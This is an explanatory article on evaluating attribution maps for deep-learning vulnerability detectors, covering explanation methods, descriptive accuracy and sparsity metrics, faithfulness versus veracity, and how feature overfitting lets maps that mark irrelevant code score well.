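# Descriptive accuracy of attribution maps, and how overfitted features make it misleading

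## What is an attribution map, and what would make one correct?

An attribution map gives each part of an input a number for how much that part contributed to a trained model's prediction. The parts can be the pixels of an image, the words of a text, or the tokens, lines or graph nodes of a program. Attribution maps are also called heatmaps or relevance maps, since people usually view the numbers as colour laid over the input. An explanation method is the procedure that produces the map from a model and an input.

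In software security, attribution maps accompany vulnerability detectors, which are models that predict whether source code contains a security flaw. Researchers commonly rate a map by its descriptive accuracy, which they measure by removing the parts of the code with the highest attribution scores and checking how much the prediction changes. Some maps with high descriptive accuracy have still marked code unrelated to the flaw. Whether such a map is wrong depends on whether it is meant to describe the model or the code.

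### A flawed function and a detector

The C function below copies a name out of a network packet.

```c
1  int read_name(const char *packet, size_t len) {
2      char name[64];
3      if (packet == NULL)
4          return -1;
5      memcpy(name, packet, len);
6      return save_name(name, len);
7  }
```

Line 2 reserves a 64-byte buffer, and line 5 copies `len` bytes into it without first checking that `len` is at most 64. If the sender of the packet controls its length, a 200-byte packet will cause a buffer overflow, writing 136 bytes past the end of the buffer over whatever the program keeps there. Adding a line before the copy that returns an error when `len` exceeds 64 would fix this.

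A detector receives this text and returns the probability that it is vulnerable. *Hunting for Truth* (Ganz, Rall and colleagues, 2023) writes the detector as a function $f: x \mapsto P(\text{vuln} \mid x)$, where $x$ is a piece of code. The detector reports the code when the probability passes a threshold. Users can move that threshold to trade missed flaws against false alarms (Ganz, *Software Defect Localization Using Explainable Deep Learning*, 2023).

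Detectors differ in the form of $x$. Some read the code as a sequence of tokens, the smallest units of the language. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) rebuilt one of these, VulDeePecker, for their experiments in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*. VulDeePecker cuts a program into snippets, replaces variable names and numbers with placeholders, and truncates or pads every snippet to 50 tokens. Line 5 would become nine tokens, `memcpy ( VAR0 , VAR1 , VAR2 ) ;`, and the 64 in line 2 would become something like `INT0`. The network receives each token as a vector of 200 numbers. An analyst who sees `INT0` marked may well think of a buffer size, but the network never received the value 64.

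Other detectors, such as Devign and ReVeal, represent the code as a graph. The nodes come from a syntax tree, in which the call to `memcpy` is one node and its three arguments are nodes below it. Control-flow edges link statements in the order in which they can run. Data-flow edges link the place where a variable gets its value to the places that use it, such as the edge from the parameter `len` in line 1 to the third argument in line 5. A graph neural network gives every node a vector, updates it several times (eight in ReVeal) using the vectors of its neighbours, and then combines all the vectors into one prediction.

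A probability alone might be enough for seven lines of code, but if a detector reports 0.93 for a function of several hundred lines, the analyst still has to read all of it. *Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection* (2024) phrases the developer's question as "Why my code is detected as vulnerable?" An attribution map answers with a short list of lines; Ganz and colleagues took the ten highest-ranked lines per function. The list has two uses, which need different kinds of correctness. An analyst can use it to find the bug faster, and a developer of the detector can use it to check whether the detector works for a sensible reason.

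### How explanation methods compute a map

Let $y = f(x)$ be the output and $r_i$ the relevance that the method assigns to part $i$ of the input. A positive $r_i$ counts in favour of the prediction and a negative one against it.

The simplest method takes the gradient, $r_i = \partial y / \partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes when part $i$ changes slightly. Tokens are discrete, so for code the method uses the numbers in each token's vector. Gradients can understate a feature's importance where the output levels off. For example, if $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$, the output rises with the feature until $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although removing the feature by setting it to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

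Integrated Gradients deals with this by adding up gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline input $x'$, often all zeros, to the actual input:

$$r_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the levelled-off example, with a baseline of 0, this gives the feature a relevance of 1, which is the full difference it made to the output. The choice of baseline matters because the result explains how the output differs from the output at that baseline, not the output itself.

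SmoothGrad uses no baseline. It averages plain gradients over many copies of the input, each with random noise added, to even out erratic values. In *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Discovery*, Ganz, Härterich and colleagues (2021) used 50 noisy copies and tuned the noise for descriptive accuracy on ReVeal.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts at the output and works backwards. Each unit distributes its relevance among the units that fed into it, and the total must stay the same from layer to layer: $\sum_j r_j^{(l)} = \sum_k r_k^{(l+1)}$ for every pair of neighbouring layers $l$ and $l+1$. The values that arrive at the input layer form the map.

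GradCAM, a method from computer vision, computes relevance at a late layer of the network instead of at the input. The version for graphs multiplies each node's activations in the last convolutional layer by the gradient of the output with respect to them, and adds up the products. By that layer, a node's activations contain information from its neighbours, so GradCAM can assign relevance to a node next to the one that mattered.

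The methods so far all need access to the network's weights. LIME and SHAP do without. They make many altered copies $\tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_l$ of the input by setting random entries to zero, ask the model for its output on each, and fit a linear function $g$ to the answers:

$$\min_{g} \sum_{j=1}^{l} \pi_x(\tilde{x}_j)\,\bigl(f(\tilde{x}_j) - g(\tilde{x}_j)\bigr)^2$$

In LIME, the weight $\pi_x$ is larger for copies closer to the original, and the coefficients of $g$ are the map. SHAP sets the weights so that the coefficients become Shapley values, which in game theory are the players' fair shares of a payout. LEMNA, a related method that Guo and others designed for security, fits a mixture of linear functions instead of a single one.

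Graph methods also use the edges. *Illuminati* (2023), an explanation method for graph networks in cybersecurity, describes the general task as finding the nodes, edges and attributes that contribute most to a trained network's prediction. GNNExplainer learns a mask over the edges of one graph to find a small subgraph that is as informative as possible about the prediction (it maximises mutual information). It has to repeat this search for every new graph, whereas PGExplainer trains a separate small network once, on many graphs, to predict from the node vectors which edges are important.

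Analysts read code line by line, so the relevance values of nodes and edges have to be converted into values for lines. For GNNExplainer, Ganz and colleagues gave each node the harmonic mean of the values on its edges. They then divided each syntax-tree node's value by the number of lines it spans and, for each line, added up the results from all the nodes that cover it. Without that division, the node for the whole function would outweigh the rest, because it tends to gather the relevance of everything below it. Two teams using the same detector and explanation method could still show an analyst different lines if they converted the values differently.

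### The methods disagree

If all these procedures led to roughly the same map, the choice among them would hardly matter. Warnecke and colleagues checked this on four security systems: two detectors of Android malware, one of malicious PDF files, and VulDeePecker. They ran six methods (gradients, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, LIME, SHAP and LEMNA) and compared the sets $T_i$ and $T_j$ of the $k$ highest-ranked features from each pair of methods:

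$$IS(i,j) = \frac{|T_i \cap T_j|}{k}$$

A value of 1 means the sets are identical, and 0 means they have no features in common. The comparison used the top $k = 10$ features, a plausible number for a human expert to look at, and $k = 50$ for one malware detector with very long inputs. Overall, the top features differed considerably between methods, though certain methods gave somewhat similar results. For VulDeePecker, every method produced a different top ten.

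In one of their examples, a code snippet reserves space for 50 wide characters, fills a second buffer of 100, and moves all 100 into the first, which overflows. Integrated Gradients marks the call that fills the second buffer. LIME marks the call that moves the data and gives the filling call a negative value, which means it counts as evidence against a flaw.

LIME, SHAP and LEMNA alter the input at random, so even two runs of the same method on the same input can produce different maps. On VulDeePecker, the average overlap between the top ten tokens of two runs was 0.45 for LIME, 0.44 for SHAP and 0.42 for LEMNA. Two maps that each picked ten of fifty tokens at random would overlap by 0.2 on average, so these methods do better than chance, but on average more than half of their top ten tokens change between runs. On the malware detector with the long inputs, the overlap was 0.04 or lower.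 Gradients, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation involve no randomness, so their overlap was 1.

Graph-based detectors have the same problem. Ganz and colleagues show three maps of the same ReVeal prediction for CVE-2016-1834, a real flaw in Libxml2, a widely used library for reading XML files. The flaw is a less direct version of the one in `read_name`. A function joins two strings, a length counter overflows and turns negative, the program reserves too little memory, and a `memcpy` writes past the end of it. GNNExplainer marks the line that reserves the memory. GradCAM marks the line that fetches the length, which is a good lead, but it also marks a line that comes after the copy and that the crashing program never reaches. SmoothGrad marks the line that increments the counter and, just as strongly, the return statement below it.

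Maps can disagree without any of them being wrong, because the methods compute different quantities. In the levelled-off example, the gradient is 0 and Integrated Gradients gives 1. Both are correct, because changing the input slightly would not affect the output, while removing it completely would affect the output a lot. But an analyst with three different lists of where to look still needs a standard for choosing among them.

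### Faithful to the model, or true of the code

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two standards that researchers on language models had often confused. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation shows the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst possible outcome, because the judge would trust it without good reason.

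They say people should not judge faithfulness by looking at explanations, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would need no explanation. They also say the test should not use correct answers supplied by humans, because a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction ought to look wrong. Comparing a map with the known location of a bug can be useful, but it therefore does not test faithfulness.

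Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any method will be perfectly faithful, because an explanation loses information by simplifying the model, and a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. Attribution maps also assume that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. `read_name` violates this assumption, because the 64-byte buffer in line 2 is harmless without the copy in line 5, and the copy would be harmless with a large enough buffer. A map with one number per line can't show that the danger comes from the two lines together. The unstable methods above fail a more basic requirement, common in this literature, that similar decisions should get similar explanations. Much of LIME's map changes between two runs on the same model and input.

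For security work, Ganz and colleagues add veracity, the standard that matters most to an analyst, which is how well the marked lines correspond to the real flaw. They compare it to soundness in conventional program analysis, where a tool is sound if the properties it reports for a program really hold. They call veracity an extrinsic criterion because measuring it requires outside knowledge, such as where the program crashes. Intrinsic criteria use only the model and the map, and include descriptive accuracy and sparsity, which rewards maps that mark few parts. In their terms, an intrinsic criterion can show at most that a map is suitable, meaning that it has the potential to be interpretable in practice.

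Veracity also differs from plausibility. If we added the missing length check to `read_name`, a map that marks the `memcpy` would still look convincing to anyone who knows that `memcpy` is a common source of overflows, but there would no longer be a flaw for it to match.

Even for a real flaw, "the actual location" can be ambiguous. The mistake in `read_name` is a missing check, and a map can only rank lines that exist. One could accept line 5, where the damage happens, line 2, which sets the limit, or the spot between them where the check belongs. In the Libxml2 case, the programmers put their fix seven lines above the crash, and Ganz and colleagues point out that they could instead have changed the return type of a different function. Any figure for veracity therefore depends on what one chooses to count as a match.

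An attribution map can have either faithfulness or veracity without the other. In the table, the flaw is the unchecked copy in line 5 of `read_name`, and the null-pointer test in line 3 represents code unrelated to the flaw.

| | The map marks the flaw (line 5) | The map marks unrelated code (line 3) |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The detector relied on line 5. Analyst and developer both get what they need. | The detector relied on line 3. The map is a good account of a bad detector. |
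| **Unfaithful** | The detector relied on line 3. The analyst finds the bug by luck, and the detector's fault stays hidden. | The detector relied on line 5. A bad map discredits a good detector. |

An analyst who only wants to fix `read_name` can use the map in either cell of the left column. Someone deciding whether to run the detector on a million other functions should worry about the lower left cell, where, as in the judge's situation, the explanation looks right but hides the real basis of the prediction. In the right column, the analyst sees the same useless map in both rows and can't tell from it whether the detector or the explanation is bad.

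### Feature overfitting

The case in the upper right cell arises only when a detector relies on irrelevant code but still predicts well enough for people to use it. This is called feature overfitting, where a model relies on features that predict the label in its dataset but have no bearing on the real task. Ganz and colleagues give the example of a model that has to tell boats from cars. Boats appear on water, so the model can succeed by recognising water without learning anything about boats. Its performance drops sharply if the water is removed from the picture.

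The same could happen with `read_name` if most of the flawed functions in a training set came from a project whose programmers test every pointer against `NULL`, and most of the clean ones came from a project whose programmers rarely do. The null test would then be an artifact, a feature that correlates with the label only because of how someone collected the data. A detector that responded to `== NULL` would correctly flag `read_name`, but because of the null test on line 3 rather than the flaw on line 5. It would still flag the function after a programmer fixed line 5.

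Feature overfitting differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises peculiarities of its training examples and does badly on new ones. Developers detect ordinary overfitting by holding out some data and checking whether the model is less accurate on it than on the training data. Feature overfitting can occur without such a gap, because if the test functions come from the same two projects as the training functions, the null test predicts their labels just as well.

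In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) distinguish overfitting features from shortcut features by where a decision rule that uses them fails. A rule based on overfitting features works on the training data but fails on new data from the same source, while one based on shortcut features passes that test but fails on data that differ systematically. In their toy experiment, a network learned to separate stars from moons in pictures where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. It easily classified new pictures with that layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes changed places, because it had learned their positions. They also cite a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray images from several hospitals but did surprisingly poorly on images from new ones. It had learned to recognise the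 hospital, partly from a metal token visible in the scan, and based its predictions on each hospital's rate of pneumonia.

Feature overfitting therefore means nearly the same thing as shortcut learning, but it is not what Geirhos and colleagues mean by overfitting features. A shortcut is identified by its failure on different data, whereas feature overfitting is defined by the feature's irrelevance, whether or not anyone has yet found data on which it fails. For vulnerability detectors, the natural place to look for such data is another software project. *Broken Promises* (Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) reports that detectors can achieve high performance only when the training and test code come from the same project.

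## How is descriptive accuracy calculated, and what does a score say?

Descriptive accuracy is meant to test a map's faithfulness by experiment. If the detector relied on line 5 of `read_name`, deleting that line should change its output.

### The procedure

1. Run the model on the input and note the predicted class $c$ and its score.
2. Compute the attribution map and rank the parts of the input from most to least relevant.
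3. Remove the top-ranked part, run the model again and record the new score of class $c$.
4. Remove the next part as well, record the score again, and continue up to some largest number $k$.
5. Do the same for every input in the test set and average the scores at each $k$.
6. Plot the averages against $k$ and take the area under the curve.

Warnecke and colleagues write the score after $k$ removals as

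$$\mathrm{DA}_k(x, f) = f(x \mid x_1 = 0, \dots, x_k = 0)_c$$

$x_1, \dots, x_k$ are the $k$ most relevant features, regardless of their position in the input, and "removing" a feature means setting it to zero. The subscript $c$ is the class the model predicted for the intact input, and it stays the same even if the other class becomes more probable as features are removed. If a detector gives `read_name` a probability of 0.94 of being vulnerable, $c$ is "vulnerable" and the starting score is 0.94. If it gives another function a probability of 0.06 of being vulnerable, $c$ is "clean" and the starting score is again 0.94.

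Calculating the score requires no information about where the flaw is, or whether there is one. The relevance values affect the score only by setting the order in which tokens are removed. A map that gives three tokens the values 0.9, 0.05 and 0.04 therefore gets the same score as one that gives them 0.35, 0.34 and 0.33.

### Two maps compared

Suppose two explanation methods produce maps A and B for the same prediction, which has a score of 0.94. Removing the top one, two and three tokens of map A lowers the score to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Removing the top tokens of map B instead lowers it only to 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. One can report either the remaining score or the drop from 0.94.

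| Tokens removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score left, map A | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.473 |
| Score left, map B | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.873 |
| Drop, map A | 0 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.467 |
| Drop, map B | 0 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.067 |

Each area is measured under straight lines joining the points, then divided by three, the number of removals, to keep it between 0 and 1. For the score left by map A, the areas under the three segments are 0.77, 0.45 and 0.20. Their sum is 1.42, and dividing by three gives 0.473.

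Map A is better under both conventions, with the smaller area if one reports what is left and the larger area if one reports the drop. Someone who mistook the first two rows for drops would pick map B.

A good order also makes the area smaller. If map A had listed its three tokens in reverse, the score after three removals would still be 0.10, since the same tokens would be gone. But the score would probably fall later, which would make the area under the remaining score larger.

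### The direction changes between papers

Papers in this field use the name "descriptive accuracy" for two different quantities, which are easy to confuse. Warnecke and colleagues use it for the score that is left after removing the top-ranked features, so a better explanation has a lower descriptive accuracy, although the name suggests the opposite. In their 2021 study of graph networks, Ganz and colleagues define it as the drop in the model's accuracy after removing the top $k$ percent of a graph's nodes, so higher is better. In *Hunting for Truth*, Ganz and colleagues say they follow the strategy of Warnecke's team, but they again report the drop, this time after removing the ten highest-ranked lines.

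The two later studies use a different sign and also measure a different quantity, so subtraction alone can't convert one figure into the other. Warnecke's team tracks the score of one class, whereas Ganz's team tracks the model's performance over the test set, for instance its accuracy, the share of functions it labels correctly. Suppose the detector flags `read_name` as vulnerable when its score is above 0.5. Map A's first removal lowers the score from 0.94 to 0.60, which doesn't change accuracy because the detector still flags the function. The second removal lowers the score to 0.30, so the detector mislabels the function and accuracy falls. Map B's removals never take the score below 0.5, so they don't reduce accuracy.

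Accuracy also depends on the true labels, which can penalise a faithful map. If the detector wrongly flags a clean function because of a null test, and the map correctly marks that test, deleting it would correct the answer and raise accuracy. Under the formula of Warnecke's team, the same deletion would count in the map's favour.

Accuracy can also fall only so far. One detector in the 2021 study started at about 84% on a dataset with equal numbers of vulnerable and non-vulnerable samples, so it could lose only about 34 percentage points before it did no better than guessing. Devign started at about 56%, so Ganz and colleagues instead measured the drop in its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of flaws found. Areas for different detectors are therefore hard to compare.

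The amount of code removed matters too. The 2021 study removed 1, 5, 10, 15, 30, 50 and 75% of the nodes, because code graphs vary a lot in size. *Hunting for Truth* removed a fixed ten lines, which is about what an analyst could inspect. Removing ten lines would delete all of `read_name`, whatever the map looked like, but only about 3% of a 300-line function.

### Results on four security systems

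Warnecke and colleagues measured the descriptive accuracy of the same six explanation methods on the same four systems. Drebin+ detects Android malware from an app's properties, such as the permissions it requests, and the team trained and tested it on 129,013 apps. Mimicus+ classifies PDF files from 135 properties, and its dataset had 5,000 harmless and 5,000 malicious documents. DAMD reads the raw bytecode of Android apps, which can run to 520,000 instructions. Its dataset had 2,123 apps. VulDeePecker's dataset had 39,757 code snippets, 10,444 of them flawed. The rebuilt systems classified between 91% and 99% of their test data correctly.

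How the team removed a feature depended on the input. For Drebin+ and Mimicus+, they set the feature to zero, which for a permission means that the app does not request it. For DAMD, they replaced the instruction with a no-op, an instruction that does nothing, and for VulDeePecker, they replaced the token's vector with zeros. Apps often lack a given permission, but an all-zero vector in the middle of a statement corresponds to no C token, and such an odd input could itself affect the output.

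The table gives the area under the remaining score, so lower is better. The last column is the average over the four systems.

| Method | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.446 | 0.206 | 0.499 | 0.574 | 0.431 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.474 | 0.213 | 0.504 | 0.625 | 0.454 |
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.257 | 0.919 | 0.571 | 0.582 |
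| Gradients | 0.472 | 0.213 | 0.858 | 0.856 | 0.600 |
| LEMNA | 0.656 | 0.405 | 0.983 | 0.764 | 0.702 |
| SHAP | 0.891 | 0.565 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.823 |

Integrated Gradients has the best average, with an area 48% smaller than SHAP's. The contrast is clearest on DAMD, where only Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation found instructions whose removal had a real effect. On Mimicus+, the score reached its lowest point after 25 of the 135 features were removed using either of these methods or plain gradients.

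Warnecke's team attributes these methods' lead to their access to the network's weights, which LIME, SHAP and LEMNA don't use. That explanation fits the other three systems better than it fits VulDeePecker, the only vulnerability detector of the four. On VulDeePecker, LIME ranks first by 0.003, and plain gradients rank fifth out of six even though they use the weights. The team recommends Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation in general partly because they are stable and produce sparse maps, but on descriptive accuracy alone LIME would do just as well for this detector.

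LIME and Integrated Gradients have almost identical areas on VulDeePecker, even though they contradicted each other on the snippet with the wide characters. So two methods can be equally good at lowering a detector's score on average and still point an analyst to different lines.

Scores can't be compared across columns, because the systems differ in input length, in how much of their evidence is duplicated elsewhere in the input, and in what a zero means. For example, Integrated Gradients has an area of 0.206 on Mimicus+ and 0.574 on VulDeePecker, but this difference is not evidence that it explains the PDF classifier better.

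The comparison also lacks a random ranking as a baseline. Deleting tokens at random would also lower the score somewhat, so it is hard to know whether SHAP's 0.869 on VulDeePecker is better than chance. Ganz and colleagues added such a baseline in 2021 by drawing relevance values from a uniform distribution, and a few established methods did worse than the random baseline on some detectors.

### Sparsity

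Since descriptive accuracy uses only the ranking, a map can do well on it while marking nearly everything. Warnecke and colleagues therefore pair it with a measure of sparsity. They scale the relevance values to lie between −1 and 1, make a normalised histogram $h$ of them, and calculate the share of values within a distance $t$ of zero, which they call the mass around zero:

$$\mathrm{MAZ}(t) = \int_{-t}^{t} h(z)\, dz$$

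If five tokens have the values 1, 0.1, 0.05, 0.02 and 0, four of them lie within 0.2 of zero, so the mass around zero at $t = 0.2$ is 0.8. If the values were 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the mass would be 0, but the order of the tokens, and so the descriptive accuracy, would be the same. The area under the curve of mass against $t$ summarises the result, and for this measure a larger area is better.

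For one malicious app, layer-wise relevance propagation gave 14 instructions a scaled relevance above 0.2, few enough for an analyst to check by hand, while LEMNA gave 2,048. But sparsity is useful only with descriptive accuracy, because a method could mark only a handful of meaningless features. Plain gradients came close to doing this on DAMD. Their sparsity area was 0.949 out of 1, but removing the few instructions they marked had little effect on the model's prediction score, so their descriptive accuracy area was 0.858, where lower is better. Integrated Gradients did well on both, with 0.999 for sparsity and 0.499 for descriptive accuracy.

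Sparsity also has variants. In *Hunting for Truth*, Ganz and colleagues scale the attribution values to between 0 and 1 and calculate the share of lines below 0.5. This is simpler than calculating an area, but it treats a line with a value of 0.49 the same as one with 0.

### Older relatives from image recognition

Earlier tests of attribution maps had also removed the most relevant parts first. On black-and-white images, they flipped single pixels to the opposite value. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) extended this pixel flipping to colour photographs in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, and called the result region perturbation. They replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, starting with the most relevant square, until 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, had been replaced. They repeated this ten times to even out the randomness. Random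 values fitted their view that a region is relevant if replacing its content in arbitrary ways lowers the score.

Their summary figure is the area over the perturbation curve. With $x^{(k)}$ for the image after $k$ replacements and $L$ for the number of replacements, it is

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

where the angle brackets stand for the average over all images. This is the drop convention, so larger is better. Applied to the example above, it gives $(0 + 0.34 + 0.64 + 0.84)/4 = 0.455$ for map A and about 0.068 for map B. These differ slightly from the areas in the table because the formula averages the four points instead of joining them with lines.

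Samek and colleagues tested 5,040 images from each of three collections and compared every method with a random order. Layer-wise relevance propagation did best on all three. Gradient maps did better than random, at least at first, on test images from MIT Places, which also supplied the classifier's training data. With the same classifier, they did worse than random on images from another collection, SUN397. The team's explanation is that these images lay outside the range of the training data, where the network's local slopes mean little. A method's score can therefore depend on the test inputs as much as on the method.

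### Deleting the marked parts or keeping only them

Research on language models has a close counterpart. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, collected seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. They call such a selection of passages a rationale. A rationale has no numbers attached, but one can make one out of an attribution map by taking the top $k$ parts. With $m(x)_j$ for the model's probability of the predicted class $j$, and $r$ for the rationale, they define

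$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in class score after deleting the rationale at a single $k$, and a high value is good. The top three tokens of map A have a comprehensiveness of 0.84. Sufficiency is the drop after deleting everything except the rationale. A low value is good because it means the rationale alone keeps the class score high.

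The two can conflict, as a map that marks only one line of `read_name` shows. Suppose a detector responds strongly to the 64-byte buffer in line 2 together with the copy in line 5, and weakly to the null test in line 3.

| Input | Score |
|---|---|
| The whole function | 0.94 |
| Everything except line 5 | 0.50 |
| Everything except line 3 | 0.80 |
| Only line 5 | 0.10 |
| Only line 3 | 0.40 |

Line 5 has a comprehensiveness of 0.44 and line 3 only 0.14, so marking line 5 is the better explanation by this criterion. Marking line 3 is better by sufficiency, where lower values are better, with 0.54 against 0.84 for line 5. The rankings differ because the copy has a large effect in combination with the buffer and almost none alone.

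Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such reversals can occur between comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and between either of them and a criterion called infidelity. Infidelity uses the relevance values, which descriptive accuracy does not use. To calculate it, one makes many random changes to the input, uses the map to predict how much each should change the output, and averages the squared errors.

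Shanklin and colleagues argue that this doesn't make the criteria unreliable. In their view, an explanation is faithful if it makes an accurate claim about the model, but a map or rationale doesn't come with a definite claim. It may mean that the prediction depends on the marked parts, that the marked parts are enough to produce it, or that the numbers predict how the output will change. Each criterion tests one of these readings. They class comprehensiveness and region perturbation as tests of dependence, and descriptive accuracy belongs in the same group. On this view, the choice of criterion depends on what the explanation will be used for.

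This is sound advice for vulnerability detectors. A developer who wants to know whether an alarm on `read_name` depends on the null test should delete line 3. A developer who worries that a null test might set off alarms in clean functions learns more by keeping line 3 and deleting the rest. A high descriptive accuracy resolves only the first developer's question. DeYoung and colleagues were also cautious about their own measures, writing that the best way to measure faithfulness was an open question.

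For graph networks, the usual related measure is fidelity. According to Ganz and colleagues, fidelity is calculated by removing all nodes whose relevance is above a threshold, while their descriptive accuracy is calculated by ranking the nodes and removing a fixed percentage. A threshold could remove 200 nodes for a dense map and three for a sparse one, and the dense map would probably cause the larger drop because more of the program was gone. Using a fixed percentage removes the same amount for every method, though it may also remove nodes that the map marked as unimportant.

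### Another meaning of the name

"Descriptive accuracy" also has a broader meaning. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) use it for how well an interpretation method captures what a model has learned. They distinguish it from predictive accuracy, which is how well the model captures the relationships in the data, and relevancy, which is whether the result gives its audience any insight. They treat descriptive accuracy as a desirable property of an explanation and attach no deletion procedure to it. *Interpretable machine learning* also credits simple models with high descriptive accuracy, because people can see directly what they have learned. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) still uses the term in this general sense, as one of three basic requirements for interpretation methods.

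The deletion score is one attempt to measure this broader property, but it can fail to match it. For example, a detector might flag any function that contains either a null test or a `memcpy`. If a function contains both, a map that marks only the null test describes part of what the detector has learned. But the `memcpy` would still trigger the detector after the null test is deleted. Deleting the null test would therefore change nothing, and the map would get the worst possible score after one removal.

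### What a score licenses

Ganz and colleagues report that ReVeal no longer classifies the flawed Libxml2 code as vulnerable after they delete the two lines SmoothGrad highlights, the counter increment and the return statement. ReVeal still flags the code when they delete the line GNNExplainer highlights, which reserves the memory. SmoothGrad therefore has the better descriptive accuracy on this example.

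ReVeal's alarm therefore depended on at least one of SmoothGrad's two lines. Because both were removed at once, the result doesn't show whether the return statement contributed. The result for GNNExplainer is even less conclusive. ReVeal may not have used the line that reserves the memory, or it may have used it but the rest of the code was enough to trigger the alarm.

Neither result is evidence of where the bug is. Ganz's team points out that descriptive accuracy uses the detector twice, first to produce the prediction being explained and then to evaluate the explanation. If the detector is wrong about what makes code dangerous, the same error will affect the evaluation. Samek and colleagues had made a similar point about images, that a heatmap represents what the classifier bases its prediction on and need not match human intuition or focus on the object in the picture.

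However, they hoped the score might reveal something about the model's quality. While training a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, they found that the area over the perturbation curve correlated with the network's performance. They called this first evidence and left a proper study for later. For vulnerability detectors, such a correlation would be weak reassurance, because good performance doesn't rule out feature overfitting.

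A descriptive accuracy score applies only to the trained model, the data and the way of deleting features used in the test. In the VulDeePecker experiment, for example, replacing the top-ranked tokens in the tested snippets with zero vectors lowers the detector's score for its original prediction faster, on average, when the ranking comes from Integrated Gradients than when it comes from SHAP. To compare the two methods on a retrained detector, or with a replacement other than zeros, one would have to run the experiment again.

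## How can an explanation that marks irrelevant code score well?

An explanation can mark irrelevant code and still have high descriptive accuracy if the detector relies on that code. Deleting the code then changes the prediction, and the score measures only that change.

### A detector that learned a logging macro

Suppose most of the flawed functions in a training set came from one project, whose programmers write log messages with a macro called `LOG_EVENT`, and most of the clean functions came from projects that don't use it. The macro is harmless. Let $s$ be 1 if a function contains the macro and 0 if not, and let $v$ be 1 if it contains an unchecked copy like line 5 of `read_name` and 0 if not. After training, the detector computes

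$$f(s, v) = \sigma(-3 + 5s + v), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, and gives 0.5 when $z = 0$. The macro has five times the weight of the copy. A network could plausibly learn such weights because the macro is a single token, whereas recognising an unchecked copy requires detecting that a check is missing.

| The function contains | $z$ | Score |
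|---|---|---|
| The macro and the unchecked copy | 3 | 0.95 |
| Only the macro | 2 | 0.88 |
| Only the unchecked copy | −2 | 0.12 |
| Neither | −3 | 0.05 |

A typical flawed function from the logging project contains both the macro and the copy, and scores 0.95. Suppose one explanation method marks the macro and another marks the copy. Deleting the macro lowers the score by 0.83, to 0.12, while deleting the copy lowers it by 0.07, to 0.88. The map that marks the macro therefore scores much better on descriptive accuracy, although a programmer would have to fix the copy.

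A more careful explanation method would not help. Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of zero for both inputs, attributes 0.75 to the macro and 0.15 to the copy, which fairly describes how $f$ works. In any detector that adds positive weights inside a sigmoid, deleting the part with the larger weight lowers the output more. Training sets those weights, so it also determines which map scores higher.

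Measuring the drop in accuracy over a test set, as Ganz and colleagues do, leads to the same ranking. Suppose the test set has 100 flawed functions, 90 with the macro, and 100 clean ones, 10 with the macro. The detector responds to little besides the macro, so if it raises an alarm at scores above 0.5, it labels 180 of the 200 functions correctly, an accuracy of 90%. With the macro deleted everywhere, the detector raises no alarms, and accuracy falls to 50%. Deleting the unchecked copies changes no label, so accuracy stays at 90%.

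The last figure is odd because removing a function's only unchecked copy fixes the flaw. The test set still labels the function as flawed, so the detector gets credit for flagging harmless code.

This problem would not arise with a detector that had learned the flaw, such as $\sigma(-3 + 6v)$. Deleting the copy would lower the score from 0.95 to 0.05, and deleting the macro would not change it. Descriptive accuracy would favor the map that an analyst wants, because the detector's score would depend on the flaw the analyst is looking for.

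### Real evidence can score zero

Suppose further training makes the first detector weight unchecked copies as heavily as the macro, so that it computes $\sigma(-3 + 5s + 5v)$. It now catches flawed functions that lack the macro, scoring them 0.88 instead of 0.12. A function with both features scores 0.999, and deleting either one still leaves 0.88. The largest drop any map can achieve with one deletion has therefore shrunk from 0.83 to 0.12, even though the detector has improved.

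In the extreme case, the drop disappears. Imagine a version of `read_name` that copies the packet into two buffers, both times without checking the length. Let $a$ and $b$ stand for the two copies, and let a detector compute

$$g(a, b) = \sigma(-3 + 6 \cdot \max(a, b))$$

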